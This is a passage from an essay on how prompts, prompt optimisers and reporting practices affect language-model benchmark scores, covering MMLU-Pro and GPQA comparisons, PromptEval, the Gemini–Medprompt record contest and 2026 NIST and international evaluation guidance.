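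More effort doesn't always help, though. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of resampled results for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex in only 14.5% for GPT-5. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus with Claude Code barely changed its result. A specialised scaffold may add little once a model has a competent one, even if a bad scaffold would greatly reduce its performance.

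In a July note, METR (2026) sensibly suggests that a raw score is fine if extra spending hardly changes it, but that the measure has to account for spending if more of it raises the score a lot. Simple recall questions probably belong in the first group, while questions that need long calculations may not.

### Why no prompt search can prove a ceiling

A search reports the best of the prompts it tried. The best of all reasonable prompts must be at least as good, and may be better:

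highest S(M, Q) among prompts tried ≤ highest S(M, Q) among all reasonable prompts

No search can try every possible prompt. A search may also stop improving before it finds the highest accuracy the model can reach, either because it never tried the kind of prompt that would help or because a tight limit on reply length lowers accuracy with every prompt.

Random sampling allows a weaker claim. If an evaluator draws 60 prompts at random from a source and none reaches the threshold, then with 95% confidence fewer than 5% of the prompts from that source would reach it, because 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. This bound doesn't apply to prompts from other sources. If all 60 included an instruction to answer immediately, a prompt that let the model reason might still reach the threshold.

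The only certain upper limit on accuracy is 100%, which is a useful bound for a model that scores 96% but not for one that scores 40%. The definition needs the word "reasonable" because without it nearly every model would seem to know nearly everything. In tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, models averaged 92.3% when the prompt contained the test question and its answer.

Evaluators can still become confident that a model lacks an ability. Suppose they start out thinking it equally likely that a model has the ability or not. Under a careless prompt, a model that has it would still score low 40% of the time, and one that lacks it would score low 95% of the time. After a low score, the chance that the model has the ability is:

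(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 30%

Suppose they also fix the format, allow long reasoning, try several optimisers and fine-tune the model, so that a model with the ability would score low only 5% of the time. The same calculation then gives 5%. These percentages are invented, and the 5% miss rate is the hardest to justify in practice. Researchers can estimate it through experiments with hidden abilities, but only for abilities that resemble the ones they have hidden.

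Even a good estimate can go out of date. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that later advances in scaffolding or training could undermine a limit developers set when they released a model's weights. A company can retest and restrict a hosted model, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

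## Which prompt a fair comparison should use

It isn't obvious that two models should get the same prompt when they are compared. A shared prompt may suit one model better, but if each model gets its own, the result depends partly on how well somebody wrote or searched for those prompts. Evaluators have chosen differently, so a model's "score" can now refer to at least four different quantities.

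### Four quantities with one name

In the notation S(M, P), for a model M and a set of prompts:

| Score | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prompt | S(M, P₀), with the same P₀ for every model | Which model does better with exactly this text? |
| Best prompt | The highest S(M, P) in the set | Which model does better for someone who will tune the prompt? |
| Average | The mean of S(M, P) over the set | Which model does better for someone who picks a prompt from the set without testing it? |
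| Worst prompt | The lowest S(M, P) in the set | Which model holds up better when the prompt is bad? |

Testing a model with more prompts can only raise its best score and lower its worst, so neither score means much unless the evaluator limits which prompts count.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet against o3 Mini

Aali and colleagues tested both models on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with five prompting methods, and their results are enough to work out all four scores. The last column shows Claude's lead in points.

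| Prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 Mini | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | 76.3% | 77.1% | −0.8 |
| DSPy template | 77.7% | 78.4% | −0.7 |
| DSPy template with reasoning | 79.7% | 76.2% | 3.5 |
| Bootstrap few-shot | 80.1% | 76.5% | 3.6 |
| MIPROv2 | 80.6% | 76.1% | 4.5 |
| **Average** | 78.9% | 76.9% | 2.0 |
| **Best** | 80.6% | 78.4% | 2.2 |
| **Worst** | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.2 |

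o3 Mini wins with the shared baseline, and Claude wins on the other three measures. But the 95% interval around each score extends about 3 points either way. If the two models' errors were independent, the margin for the gap between them would be about 4 points:

√(2.7² + 3.1²) ≈ 4.1

The leads of 0.8 and 0.2 points, or eight questions and two, are therefore no evidence that either model is better. The leads of 2.0 and 2.2 points are weak evidence for Claude. Both models answered the same questions, which may narrow the margin, but a 2.2-point lead would be statistically significant only if one model was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 126 of the 1,000 questions, so they would have to miss largely the same ones. Only the 4.5-point lead with MIPROv2's prompts clearly exceeds the margin, but the two models had different prompts in that comparison.

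Using all 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro would shrink the margin of error to a little over one percentage point, which would probably be enough to detect a true lead of two points.

Claude's two-point average lead depends on how many reasoning prompts the researchers happened to include, and testing more questions would not change that. Three of the five prompts ask for reasoning, and Claude leads by an average of 3.9 points on those. On the other two, o3 Mini leads by about 0.75 points. If only one prompt in ten had asked for reasoning, o3 Mini would have come out ahead overall.

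### Why HELM gives every model the same prompt

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) created HELM, presented in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, to make language models easier to compare. Before HELM, the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of its core tests, and developers who used the same test often ran it differently. On HellaSwag, for example, some reported scores after fine-tuning and others from prompting alone. Liang and colleagues ran 30 models under the same conditions and raised the coverage to 96%.

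"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" argues mainly that, to measure the model, evaluators should hold everything else as constant as they can. The paper also uses simple prompts to encourage developers to build models that respond well to plain language, "rather than requiring model-specific incantations". If evaluators tuned the prompt for each model, a model that needed strange phrasing would lose no marks for it, and users would have to deal with the inconvenience.

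Liang and colleagues concede that a model may do poorly with their prompts and well with others. I think this weakens the argument from control more than it may seem to, because the same prompt can put different models under different conditions. On MedCalc-Bench, for example, an answer-only prompt can hold back Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not o3 Mini, which reasons anyway.

A benchmark's official prompt may also give unusually high scores. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) compared the original instructions for ten simple language tasks with paraphrases, using four early OpenAI models. The original wording beat the estimated average of the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases, and for the oldest model, davinci, it added 21 points on average. The models may have seen the original wording in training, or the benchmark's makers may have written clearer instructions. If familiarity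 is the reason, giving every model the same prompt favours whichever has seen it most.

### Tuning a prompt for each model

Companies building a product usually pick a model and then adjust the prompt to it. Sadjoli and colleagues argue that tests meant to guide this choice should also adjust the prompt to each model. They call a test with one fixed prompt "model-centric", and one that looks for the best combination of model and prompt application-centric. As an example of how different prompt formats suit different models, they cite Anthropic's advice to structure prompts for Claude with text markers called XML tags.

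*TP-Eval* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) goes further and defines a model's true capability as its performance under its own optimal prompt, because users also refine their prompts. The paper tested small models that read images as well as text. On one task, judging whether a person in a picture was wearing a helmet, LLaVA scored 88% and DeepSeek 61% with a long instruction that began "Evaluate if the individual". When nearly the same words formed a question, LLaVA scored 69% and DeepSeek 83%, so which model did better on that task depended largely on the prompt they shared.

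The effect was much smaller across all 83 tasks in the test. Prompts tuned for each model raised LLaVA from 50.4% to 54.4%, InternVL from 54.6% to 56.9% and DeepSeek from 55.2% to 57.3%, and the models' ranking did not change.

A tuned score can still understate a model's true capability, or overstate it. In one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, a prompt defined option A as normal behaviour and option B as abnormal, although the benchmark had shuffled the options. The resulting score was misleadingly high.

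The argument that buyers tune their prompts is strong for a company testing models on its own task, but much weaker for a public leaderboard of exam questions. A buyer who will tune a prompt for insurance claims needs to know how well each model handles insurance claims with a tuned prompt, and a tuned MMLU score doesn't measure that.

### Averaging over many prompts

Mizrahi and colleagues want evaluators to use many paraphrases and to choose the summary that fits their purpose. They suggest the best score for someone building one product around a fixed prompt, and the average for a developer announcing a new model. For a platform with many uses, they propose a combined score that penalises a model whose best result is far above its average:

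combined = best × (1 − (best − average))

Falcon-7B, a small model from 2023, scored 0.74 on a rhyming task with its best prompt but averaged only 0.17 across prompts. The gap of 0.57 reduces its combined score to 0.74 × (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.32. On MMLU-Pro, the formula gives Claude 79.2% and o3 Mini 77.2%, the same two-point lead as on the simple average. The formula makes a substantial difference to a comparison only when models differ greatly in how far their best score exceeds their average.

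The evidence for huge differences comes from old models and from tasks such as writing a word without a given letter. On 15 tasks from another benchmark, BIG-bench Hard, the rankings under different paraphrases agreed much more closely. None of the tasks came from MMLU, so these results help explain why averaging could matter, but they are weak evidence of how much it would matter on MMLU.

The best score among many paraphrases tends to overstate how well that prompt works (the winner's curse), so Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking it on fresh questions. When data was limited, Habba and colleagues got better results by choosing each part of the prompt separately, such as the option labels, separator and wording, than by taking the single prompt with the highest score. For each part, they chose the version with the best average score across variations in the other parts.

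The average is much easier to estimate. An evaluator can draw a random paraphrase of the prompt for each question and run the benchmark once. This takes about as much compute as an ordinary run and gives an unbiased estimate of the average over all the paraphrases. Mizrahi and colleagues used this method for the OpenAI models, repeating it 20 times. An evaluator can't identify the best or worst prompt from one such run, because each paraphrase is used on only a few questions.

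### How PromptEval estimates the whole distribution

Running every prompt on every question is expensive. HELM's first round cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models, so repeating it with 100 prompts would have cost about $3.8 million. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the scores of 100 templates on the budget of two to four ordinary runs.

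Picture a table with a row for each template and a column for each question. PromptEval fills in a small share of the cells with real replies, chosen so that every template and every question appears about equally often. It then fits a formula borrowed from educational testing. In the simplest version, each template has a quality t, each question has a difficulty d, and

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(t − d))

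A template with t = 1 has a 73% chance of success on a question with d = 0 and a 27% chance on one with d = 2. The formula predicts the marks for the empty cells, and each template's estimated score combines these with its real marks.

Suppose a template has run on 20 of 100 questions and got 16 right. Its raw score is 80%, but those 20 questions may have been easy. Other templates' results on the same questions help to show whether they were. If the formula predicts 70% on the remaining 80 questions, the estimate is:

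(16 + 0.70 × 80) / 100 = 72%

More advanced versions also use features of each template's text, such as whether it contains colons or dashes, so that results from one template can be used in the estimates for similar ones.

Maia Polo and colleagues treat the median of these estimates as typical performance. They treat the 95% quantile, the score that only the top 5% of templates exceed, as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as the performance of a user who knows little about prompting. These two quantiles are better measures than the best and worst scores because they don't depend on a single odd template, but they take more data to estimate than the median. On MMLU, 200 replies per subject, less than 1% of the full table, were enough for a good estimate of the median but not of the two quantiles.

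The simple formula assumes that a better template improves the odds of a correct answer on every question. That can't be quite right, because new prompts regularly correct some answers while making others wrong. Many of the formula's errors on individual questions presumably cancel in the averages. When Maia Polo and colleagues checked their estimates against complete tables of results, PromptEval was much more accurate than averaging each template's observed scores.

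They also ran all 100 templates in full on MMLU with 15 open models. Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template, so any one of them would have identified the best model. Within individual subjects, the gap between a model's best and worst templates averaged around 10 points. Much of this could be luck. A subject has about 246 questions on average, and at 65% accuracy, 100 equally good templates with marks correlated at 0.75 would differ by 7 or 8 points from best to worst by chance alone. The templates that did well also varied from model to model, and none was best for all of them.

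PromptEval can summarise accuracy across a set of prompts with little compute, but someone still has to choose the set. Maia Polo and colleagues list how to choose it as an open question, and the Claude and o3 Mini figures show how much the choice can affect measured accuracy.

### Gemini Ultra, GPT-4 and Medprompt

In December 2023, Google and Microsoft published competing MMLU records using different prompting methods. Google's *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) reported that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.04%, the first result above the benchmark's estimate of 89.8% for human experts. It compared this with GPT-4's previous record of 86.4%.

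The two scores came from different methods. GPT-4 scored 86.4% with an ordinary prompt containing five demonstrations. Google had Gemini Ultra write 32 chains of thought for each question. If enough of them agreed on an answer, Google used that answer. Otherwise, it used the model's most probable answer without any chain of thought. Google set the required level of agreement using validation questions.

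Google's own table also contained the matching comparisons:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five demonstrations | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of thought with a fallback | 90.04% | 87.29% |

GPT-4 led by 2.7 points with the first method, which used five demonstrations, and Gemini Ultra led by 2.75 with the second. On about 14,000 questions, the margin of error for such a gap is less than one point, so sampling error doesn't explain either lead. Switching from the first method to the second added 6.3 points to Gemini Ultra's score but only 0.9 to GPT-4's. With the first method, Gemini Ultra also scored well below the human estimate.

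Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, replied within days with *Steering at the Frontier* (2023), which reported 90.10% for GPT-4 using an extended version of a method called Medprompt. Microsoft researchers had developed Medprompt for medical exams, and *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) reports that it took GPT-4 past 90% on questions in the style of the US licensing exam. According to *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), Medprompt adds similar solved questions to the prompt as demonstrations, with reasoning written by GPT-4. GPT-4 then answers the question several times with the options in different orders, and the method combines the answers.

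With the original Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 89.1% on MMLU using five calls per question and 89.56% using 20. To beat Google's figure, Microsoft added simpler prompts and a procedure for choosing between the answers, which raised the total to 31 calls. The final version won by 0.06 points, or about eight questions. It also needed GPT-4's confidence scores, which customers couldn't yet get, so they couldn't have reproduced the record at the time.

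Microsoft's chart attributes GPT-4's starting score of 86.4% to the November 2023 version. Google's table lists 86.4% as a previously reported score, so it may belong to an earlier version. If it does, part of the apparent 3.7-point gain from prompting came from using a newer model.

Each company had put its effort into the model it wanted to promote, and Microsoft's work took only "a couple of days". Nobody reported Gemini Ultra's score with Medprompt in this exchange, so the two record scores don't show which model was better, though they are evidence that both could pass 90% with enough help.

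### Equal budgets, equal methods and equal results

One remedy is to optimise every model's prompt equally, which could mean spending the same amount on each model or testing the same number of candidate prompts. Suppose two models each get $10 for a prompt search that scores each candidate on 100 questions. If one model costs a cent per reply and the other a tenth of a cent, the first can test 10 prompts and the second 100. If each model instead gets 16 candidates, the first model's search costs ten times as much as the second's. Equal spending makes sense for a buyer with a fixed budget, while equal numbers of candidates, which Aali and colleagues used, make more sense for a study of the models themselves.

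Even with the same number of candidates, the choice of optimiser can favour one model. Aali and colleagues also ran GEPA on MMLU-Pro:

| Model | Reasoning template, no search | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.7% | 80.6% | 79.0% |
| o3 Mini | 76.2% | 76.1% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.3% | 75.3% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.6% | 68.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.5% | 56.5% | 63.4% |
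| Qwen3 4B | 66.2% | 68.6% | 55.1% |

Qwen3 4B scores 12.1 points higher than Llama 3.3 70B with MIPROv2 but 8.3 points lower with GEPA. Both comparisons treat the models alike, because each uses the same optimiser for both. Aali and colleagues conclude that the choice of optimiser matters less than the fact that leaderboards can shift, but this seems wrong for anyone choosing between these two models. They ran a standalone version of GEPA, so its prompts may have lacked DSPy's reasoning field, which would help to explain Qwen's low score there. They also ran each search only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

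An optimiser can also fail on one model. In the tests by Sadjoli and colleagues, MIPRO produced no new prompt for Model A on MMLU. GPT-4o was the critic for all five models, and its feedback may have suited some better than others. *From Medprompt to o1* found that demonstrations hindered o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, so an optimiser that only adds demonstrations would put such a model at a disadvantage. Yet o1-preview without any special prompting largely outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt.

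People may want a fair search to bring every model equally close to its best possible score. Suppose one model scores 84% after optimisation and could reach 85%, while another scores 80% and could reach 90%. The first wins the comparison, although the second would win if both had their best prompts. Nobody knows these maximum scores for real models, and an evaluator can't prove that a search has reached them, so there is no way to guarantee that every model is equally close to its best.

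An evaluator can avoid the worst failures by keeping the plain reasoning template unless a new prompt is clearly better on plenty of validation questions. This would probably have prevented Llama's 12-point loss with MIPROv2 and Qwen's 11-point loss with GEPA. For a public comparison on a knowledge benchmark, I would give every model the plain reasoning template without any search. The optimisers in the main DSPy and HELM experiment improved on that template by only 0.1 points on average, a small gain given the disputes over budgets and methods that optimisation brings.

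## What a published score should state about its prompt

Anthropic and Epoch AI published scores ten points apart for the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI couldn't say which settings caused the gap. Readers can explain such a gap only if both testers publish how they ran the test. Two official guides from 2026 advise evaluators on what to record and report.

### The NIST draft and the Network's guide

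NIST released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) on 30 January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and preliminary and asks for comments by 31 March. NIST does not seem to have published a final version.

According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from researchers at Princeton University, the NIST draft warns that a statistical analysis may not account for prompt format, even though a different format could shift the results. The draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing the result for each question as well as the average. It describes releasing transcripts, the full record of what a model received and wrote, as an emerging practice.

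The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement. Two models can have the same accuracy even if one fails the same tasks every time and the other fails different ones on each run, but a user can plan only around the first model's failures. The researchers' evidence comes from AI agents, but Nalbandyan and colleagues' repeated runs showed that multiple-choice answers can be unstable too.

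The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, completed a guide in July 2026. The guide builds on the NIST draft and gives more detail on elicitation. It is for third-party evaluators, who test other organisations' models.

### Standard marking and flexible prompting

The Network separates how evaluators mark replies from how they obtain them. Marking should always be the same for every model, because otherwise scores may differ only because the marking does. Whether the prompts and settings should also be the same depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do may need to adapt the prompt to that model.

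This division is sensible, but its two halves overlap on multiple-choice tests. Suppose one model's prompt asks for "Answer: B" and an optimiser-written prompt for another model asks for "(B)". A marking program that looks only for the word "Answer" will read the first model's replies and miss all of the second's, so the scores can't be compared fairly even though both models were marked the same way. Evaluators can avoid this by requiring the same final answer line in every prompt and adapting only the rest.

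According to the Network, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security, and under an appendix to that chapter, developers must show that their evaluations are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. External validity means that results carry over to real conditions, so an elaborate prompt that no user would write could weaken it. Reproducibility is the most relevant to reporting, because nobody can repeat a test without its prompt and settings.

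### Two to five questions, then a large tuning set

For evaluators who do adapt prompts, the Network recommends dividing the benchmark into three sets with no questions in common:

- **An exploratory set** of about two to five questions, for trying things by hand and reading the replies.
- **A tuning set**, typically 70% to 80% of the questions, for comparing prompts and settings.
- **An evaluation set**, typically 20% to 30%, for the final score.

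Evaluators shouldn't look at the evaluation set while tuning. They should also record every change, the reason for it and its effect, including the settings they tried and dropped.

The Network refers readers to the protocol AISI published in July 2025 for more detail on the split. AISI's checklist includes establishing a baseline, running a pilot study and preventing data leaks. Its researchers report failed experiments as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. These reports also help outside readers, who need to know how many prompts failed in order to judge how much of the winning score might be luck.

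An older METR guide (2024) for testing AI agents likewise has evaluators do their elicitation on a development set. During the final test, they may repair only "spurious" failures. On a multiple-choice test, these would presumably include a bug in the answer-extraction program but not a mistake in the model's arithmetic. Under the Network's rule on marking, an evaluator who fixes the program must then re-mark every model's replies with the new version.

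### What the split costs on GPQA

Setting aside most of the questions for tuning leaves few for the final score. The table shows the effect for a model with 80% accuracy. The last two columns give the 95% interval as percentage points above and below the score.

| Benchmark | Questions | Evaluation set (20% to 30%) | Interval, all questions | Interval, evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 40 to 59 | 5.6 | 10.2 to 12.4 |
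| GPQA, full set | 448 | 90 to 134 | 3.7 | 6.8 to 8.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 2,406 to 3,610 | 0.7 | 1.3 to 1.6 |

On GPQA Diamond, setting aside 40 of the 198 questions for evaluation roughly doubles the margin of error. The split is even less practical for the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra misses about seven of the 198 questions, so the evaluation set would contain only one or two that it misses, too few for any prompt to show a measurable gain.

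MMLU-Pro has the opposite problem, because 70% of it is over 8,400 questions, more than most prompt searches need. Aali and colleagues used at most 100 validation questions. A footnote in the Network's guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is usually what matters.

An evaluator with a small test has at least three better options:

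- **Tune on other questions.** The full GPQA set has 250 questions outside Diamond. An evaluator could tune on those and keep all 198 Diamond questions for the final score. The 250 are a different mix, which might lead the search to a worse prompt but wouldn't inflate the score.
- **Rotate the sets.** The evaluator divides the 198 questions into five groups, tunes a prompt on four groups and scores it on the fifth, then repeats this until every group has had its turn. All 198 questions count towards the result, and none of them helped to choose the prompt that it tests. This takes five searches, and the result describes the search method rather than any single prompt.
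- **Skip the search.** With a fixed reasoning template, there is nothing to tune and every question can count. The tiny average gain that Aali and colleagues got from searching hardly justifies doubling the margin of error.

An evaluator who splits a small test should also balance the subjects across the parts. NIST found that the chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were particularly difficult for the 22 models it analysed, and a random set of 40 questions could easily contain too many or too few of them.

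### How much published papers disclose

Researchers usually report much less than these guides recommend. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that tested named language models on practical tasks, mostly in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They obtained the full text of 4,766 and used a DeepSeek model to extract the settings each paper reported.

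| Information | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.18% |

Each percentage covers only the papers to which the item applies. For example, the figure for reasoning comes from 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, of which 111 reported the setting.

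The 1.18% figure makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because a paper that doesn't mention tools counts as incomplete even if the researchers didn't use any. Most readers would correctly assume that no tools were used, but they can't safely guess whether a model's reasoning mode was on, and that setting can change a score by many points.

The 71.9% may overstate how often papers report their prompts, because a paper can name its strategy as "zero-shot" without printing the prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers from leading journals. Of those papers, 96.9% gave the model's version but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt.

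The share of papers that reported every applicable setting rose slowly, from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026. The audit covers applied research, so it provides only indirect evidence about scores on MMLU or GPQA, and little evidence about AI companies' own reports. For those, Gringras and Salahshoor point to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a rating of how much developers disclose, whose average score fell from 58 to 40 over its past two releases. The index covers far more than prompts, so the fall doesn't show that companies now disclose less about their prompts.

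### A reporting list with an invented result

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for papers that test language models. The shorter list below is for optimised prompts on multiple-choice benchmarks. In an invented example, an evaluator tests "Model X" on a medical exam of 1,254 four-option questions. The baseline prompt already asks for reasoning, and the optimiser adds demonstrations.

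| Item | Why readers need it | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | A change of layout alone can move a score by several points | Full text of both templates, including three demonstrations |
| Model version | Developers update models, and providers may run the same one differently | Model X, September 2026 version, from the developer's own service; tested 10 October |
| Reasoning setting | More reasoning can raise the score under the same template | Medium effort, at most 8,000 tokens per reply |
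| Scoring rule | A strict rule can mark correct answers as wrong | Last "Answer:" followed by A, B, C or D; unreadable replies score zero (6 with the baseline, 2 with the optimised prompt) |
| Data splits | They show whether the search used the test questions | 4 exploratory, 100 training, 150 validation, 1,000 test |
| Optimiser and search budget | Another method or budget could find a different prompt | Bootstrap few-shot with random search, run once; 2,400 validation replies, $6 |
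| Number of prompts tried | The more prompts compete, the luckier the winner tends to be | 16 |
| Baseline and optimised scores | The difference shows what the new prompt added | Test: 81.2% and 82.6%. Validation: 80.7% and 86.7% |
| 95% interval | It shows how much could be sampling error | Optimised score: 80.3% to 84.9%. Gain: −0.3 to 3.1 points |
| Churn | It shows how many answers changed behind the average | 44 fixed, 30 broken; 38 changed when the baseline ran twice |

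The evaluator used far fewer questions for tuning than the Network's percentages suggest, but still had 250. This left 1,000 for the test.

With these entries, a reader can work out how much of the improvement is real. The optimised prompt gained 6 points on the validation questions but only 1.4 on the test, a gap of 4.6 points. A gap of about this size is expected when choosing among 16 prompts. If the prompts were equally good and the correlation between their marks were 0.5, the best of them on 150 questions would appear about 4 points better than it is. Publishing only the 86.7% validation score would have overstated the model's accuracy by about that much.

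The test gain is uncertain because its interval includes zero. Four more replies were readable under the optimised prompt, so up to four of the 14 extra correct answers could come from formatting. When the evaluator ran the baseline prompt a second time, 38 results changed, about half of the 74 that changed with the optimised prompt. Without the repeat run, a reader might have attributed all 74 changes to the new prompt.

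A published score should name the provider, because the same model can behave differently on different services. The Network's guide mentions quantisation, which means storing a model's weights less precisely to save memory, and shorter limits on text length. It also recommends documenting whether the provider's safeguards were on. Safeguards can affect even ordinary exams. For example, a provider blocked three of the law questions in Mitra and Mahmud's test.

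Intervals around two separate scores aren't enough to compare them. Canada's AI safety institute gives an example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of the government department ISED. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. If another model gets 87, the intervals overlap, and the institute says there may be no statistical reason to think either model is better. That is right for 100 questions, because even if the second model got the same 83 right plus four more, the McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.125.

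But overlap is a poor general test of significance. With 1,000 questions and the same scores of 83% and 87%, the intervals run from 80.7% to 85.3% and from 84.9% to 89.1%, so they still overlap slightly. Yet if the two models' errors are independent, the margin of error for the difference is only about 3.1 points, which makes the four-point lead significant. Evaluators who want to support a comparison should publish an interval for the difference. Publishing results for each question would let readers calculate it themselves.

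The Canadian institute would add the evaluator's relationship with the developer to the list, which would have applied to Microsoft's tests of GPT-4.

The headline doesn't have to include all of this. "Model X scored 82.6% with an optimised prompt and 81.2% with the baseline, on 1,000 test questions" is short enough for a press release, and the rest can go in an appendix. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the Network's members agreed on something similar in February. They want headline findings that non-specialists can understand, along with a separate description of each evaluation, including any elicitation.

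### Whether published prompts leak test questions

Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published prompt may end up in a future model's training data, which could spoil the benchmark.

The risk of publishing a prompt depends on what it contains. A template with only instructions reveals no questions. The demonstrations in the invented example reveal three training questions, but the evaluator would never use those for the final score. For MMLU and GPQA, publishing a prompt adds very little risk because their questions are already online.

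Transcripts are much riskier to publish because they contain every test question, often with the right answer. For this reason, the Canadian institute recommends keeping part of a benchmark private. Evaluators can then compare a model's scores on the two parts, and a much higher score on the public part suggests that the questions have leaked. How much to withhold is still disputed, but the institute thinks it must be a large share to reduce the risk substantially, since developers can use the public part to generate similar training questions. The institute also suggests giving trusted reviewers more detail than the public.

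NIST has since started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test Data*. The programme begins with models that process images as well as text.

Keeping the prompt secret can also hide an existing leak. Optimisers sometimes copy questions and answers into a prompt, as GEPA did in Lumer and colleagues' study, and only someone who can read the prompt can check for this. If the questions are confidential, the evaluator can publish the instructions, describe the demonstrations without quoting them, and let an independent reviewer read the full prompt.

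A developer could also train a model to do well with one published template. This is harder to prevent, because evaluators need to keep using the same template to compare new scores with old ones. They could run a few unpublished rewordings alongside it. If a model did much better with the published template than with any of the rewordings, that would suggest it had been trained for that template.

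### Whether full reporting costs too much

Most of the items on this list take almost no effort to report. The evaluator has to choose a prompt, a model version, a reasoning setting and a scoring rule before running the test, and then only needs to write them down. Testing programs such as Inspect can log much of this during the test.

The most expensive items to report are those that need extra replies from the model. In the invented example, one run of 1,000 test questions costs $2.50. The full report needs three such runs (two with the baseline prompt and one with the optimised prompt) and 2,400 validation replies. These 5,400 replies cost $13.50, excluding those the optimiser used to build demonstrations. Few evaluators would find this a burden. But if a model reasons at such length that each reply costs 10 cents, the single run costs $100 and the full report $540. Running each task five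 times, as the Princeton researchers did, would cost more.

The Network recognises that third-party evaluators often have little money, but leaves open what they should prioritise. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a starting point from France's institute for AI evaluation. The institute advises evaluators to ask which decision the result will inform and what result would change that decision, then to begin with a small test and state its limits. If a buyer needs a model that scores at least 70%, and the plain template gives 85% on 1,000 questions, a prompt search is unlikely to affect the decision.

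Skipping the search also makes the report much shorter, because there is no optimiser, tuning set, second score or churn between prompts to describe. The evaluator needs to report only the exact prompt, the model version, the reasoning setting, the scoring rule, the score and its interval, all of which come from a single run.
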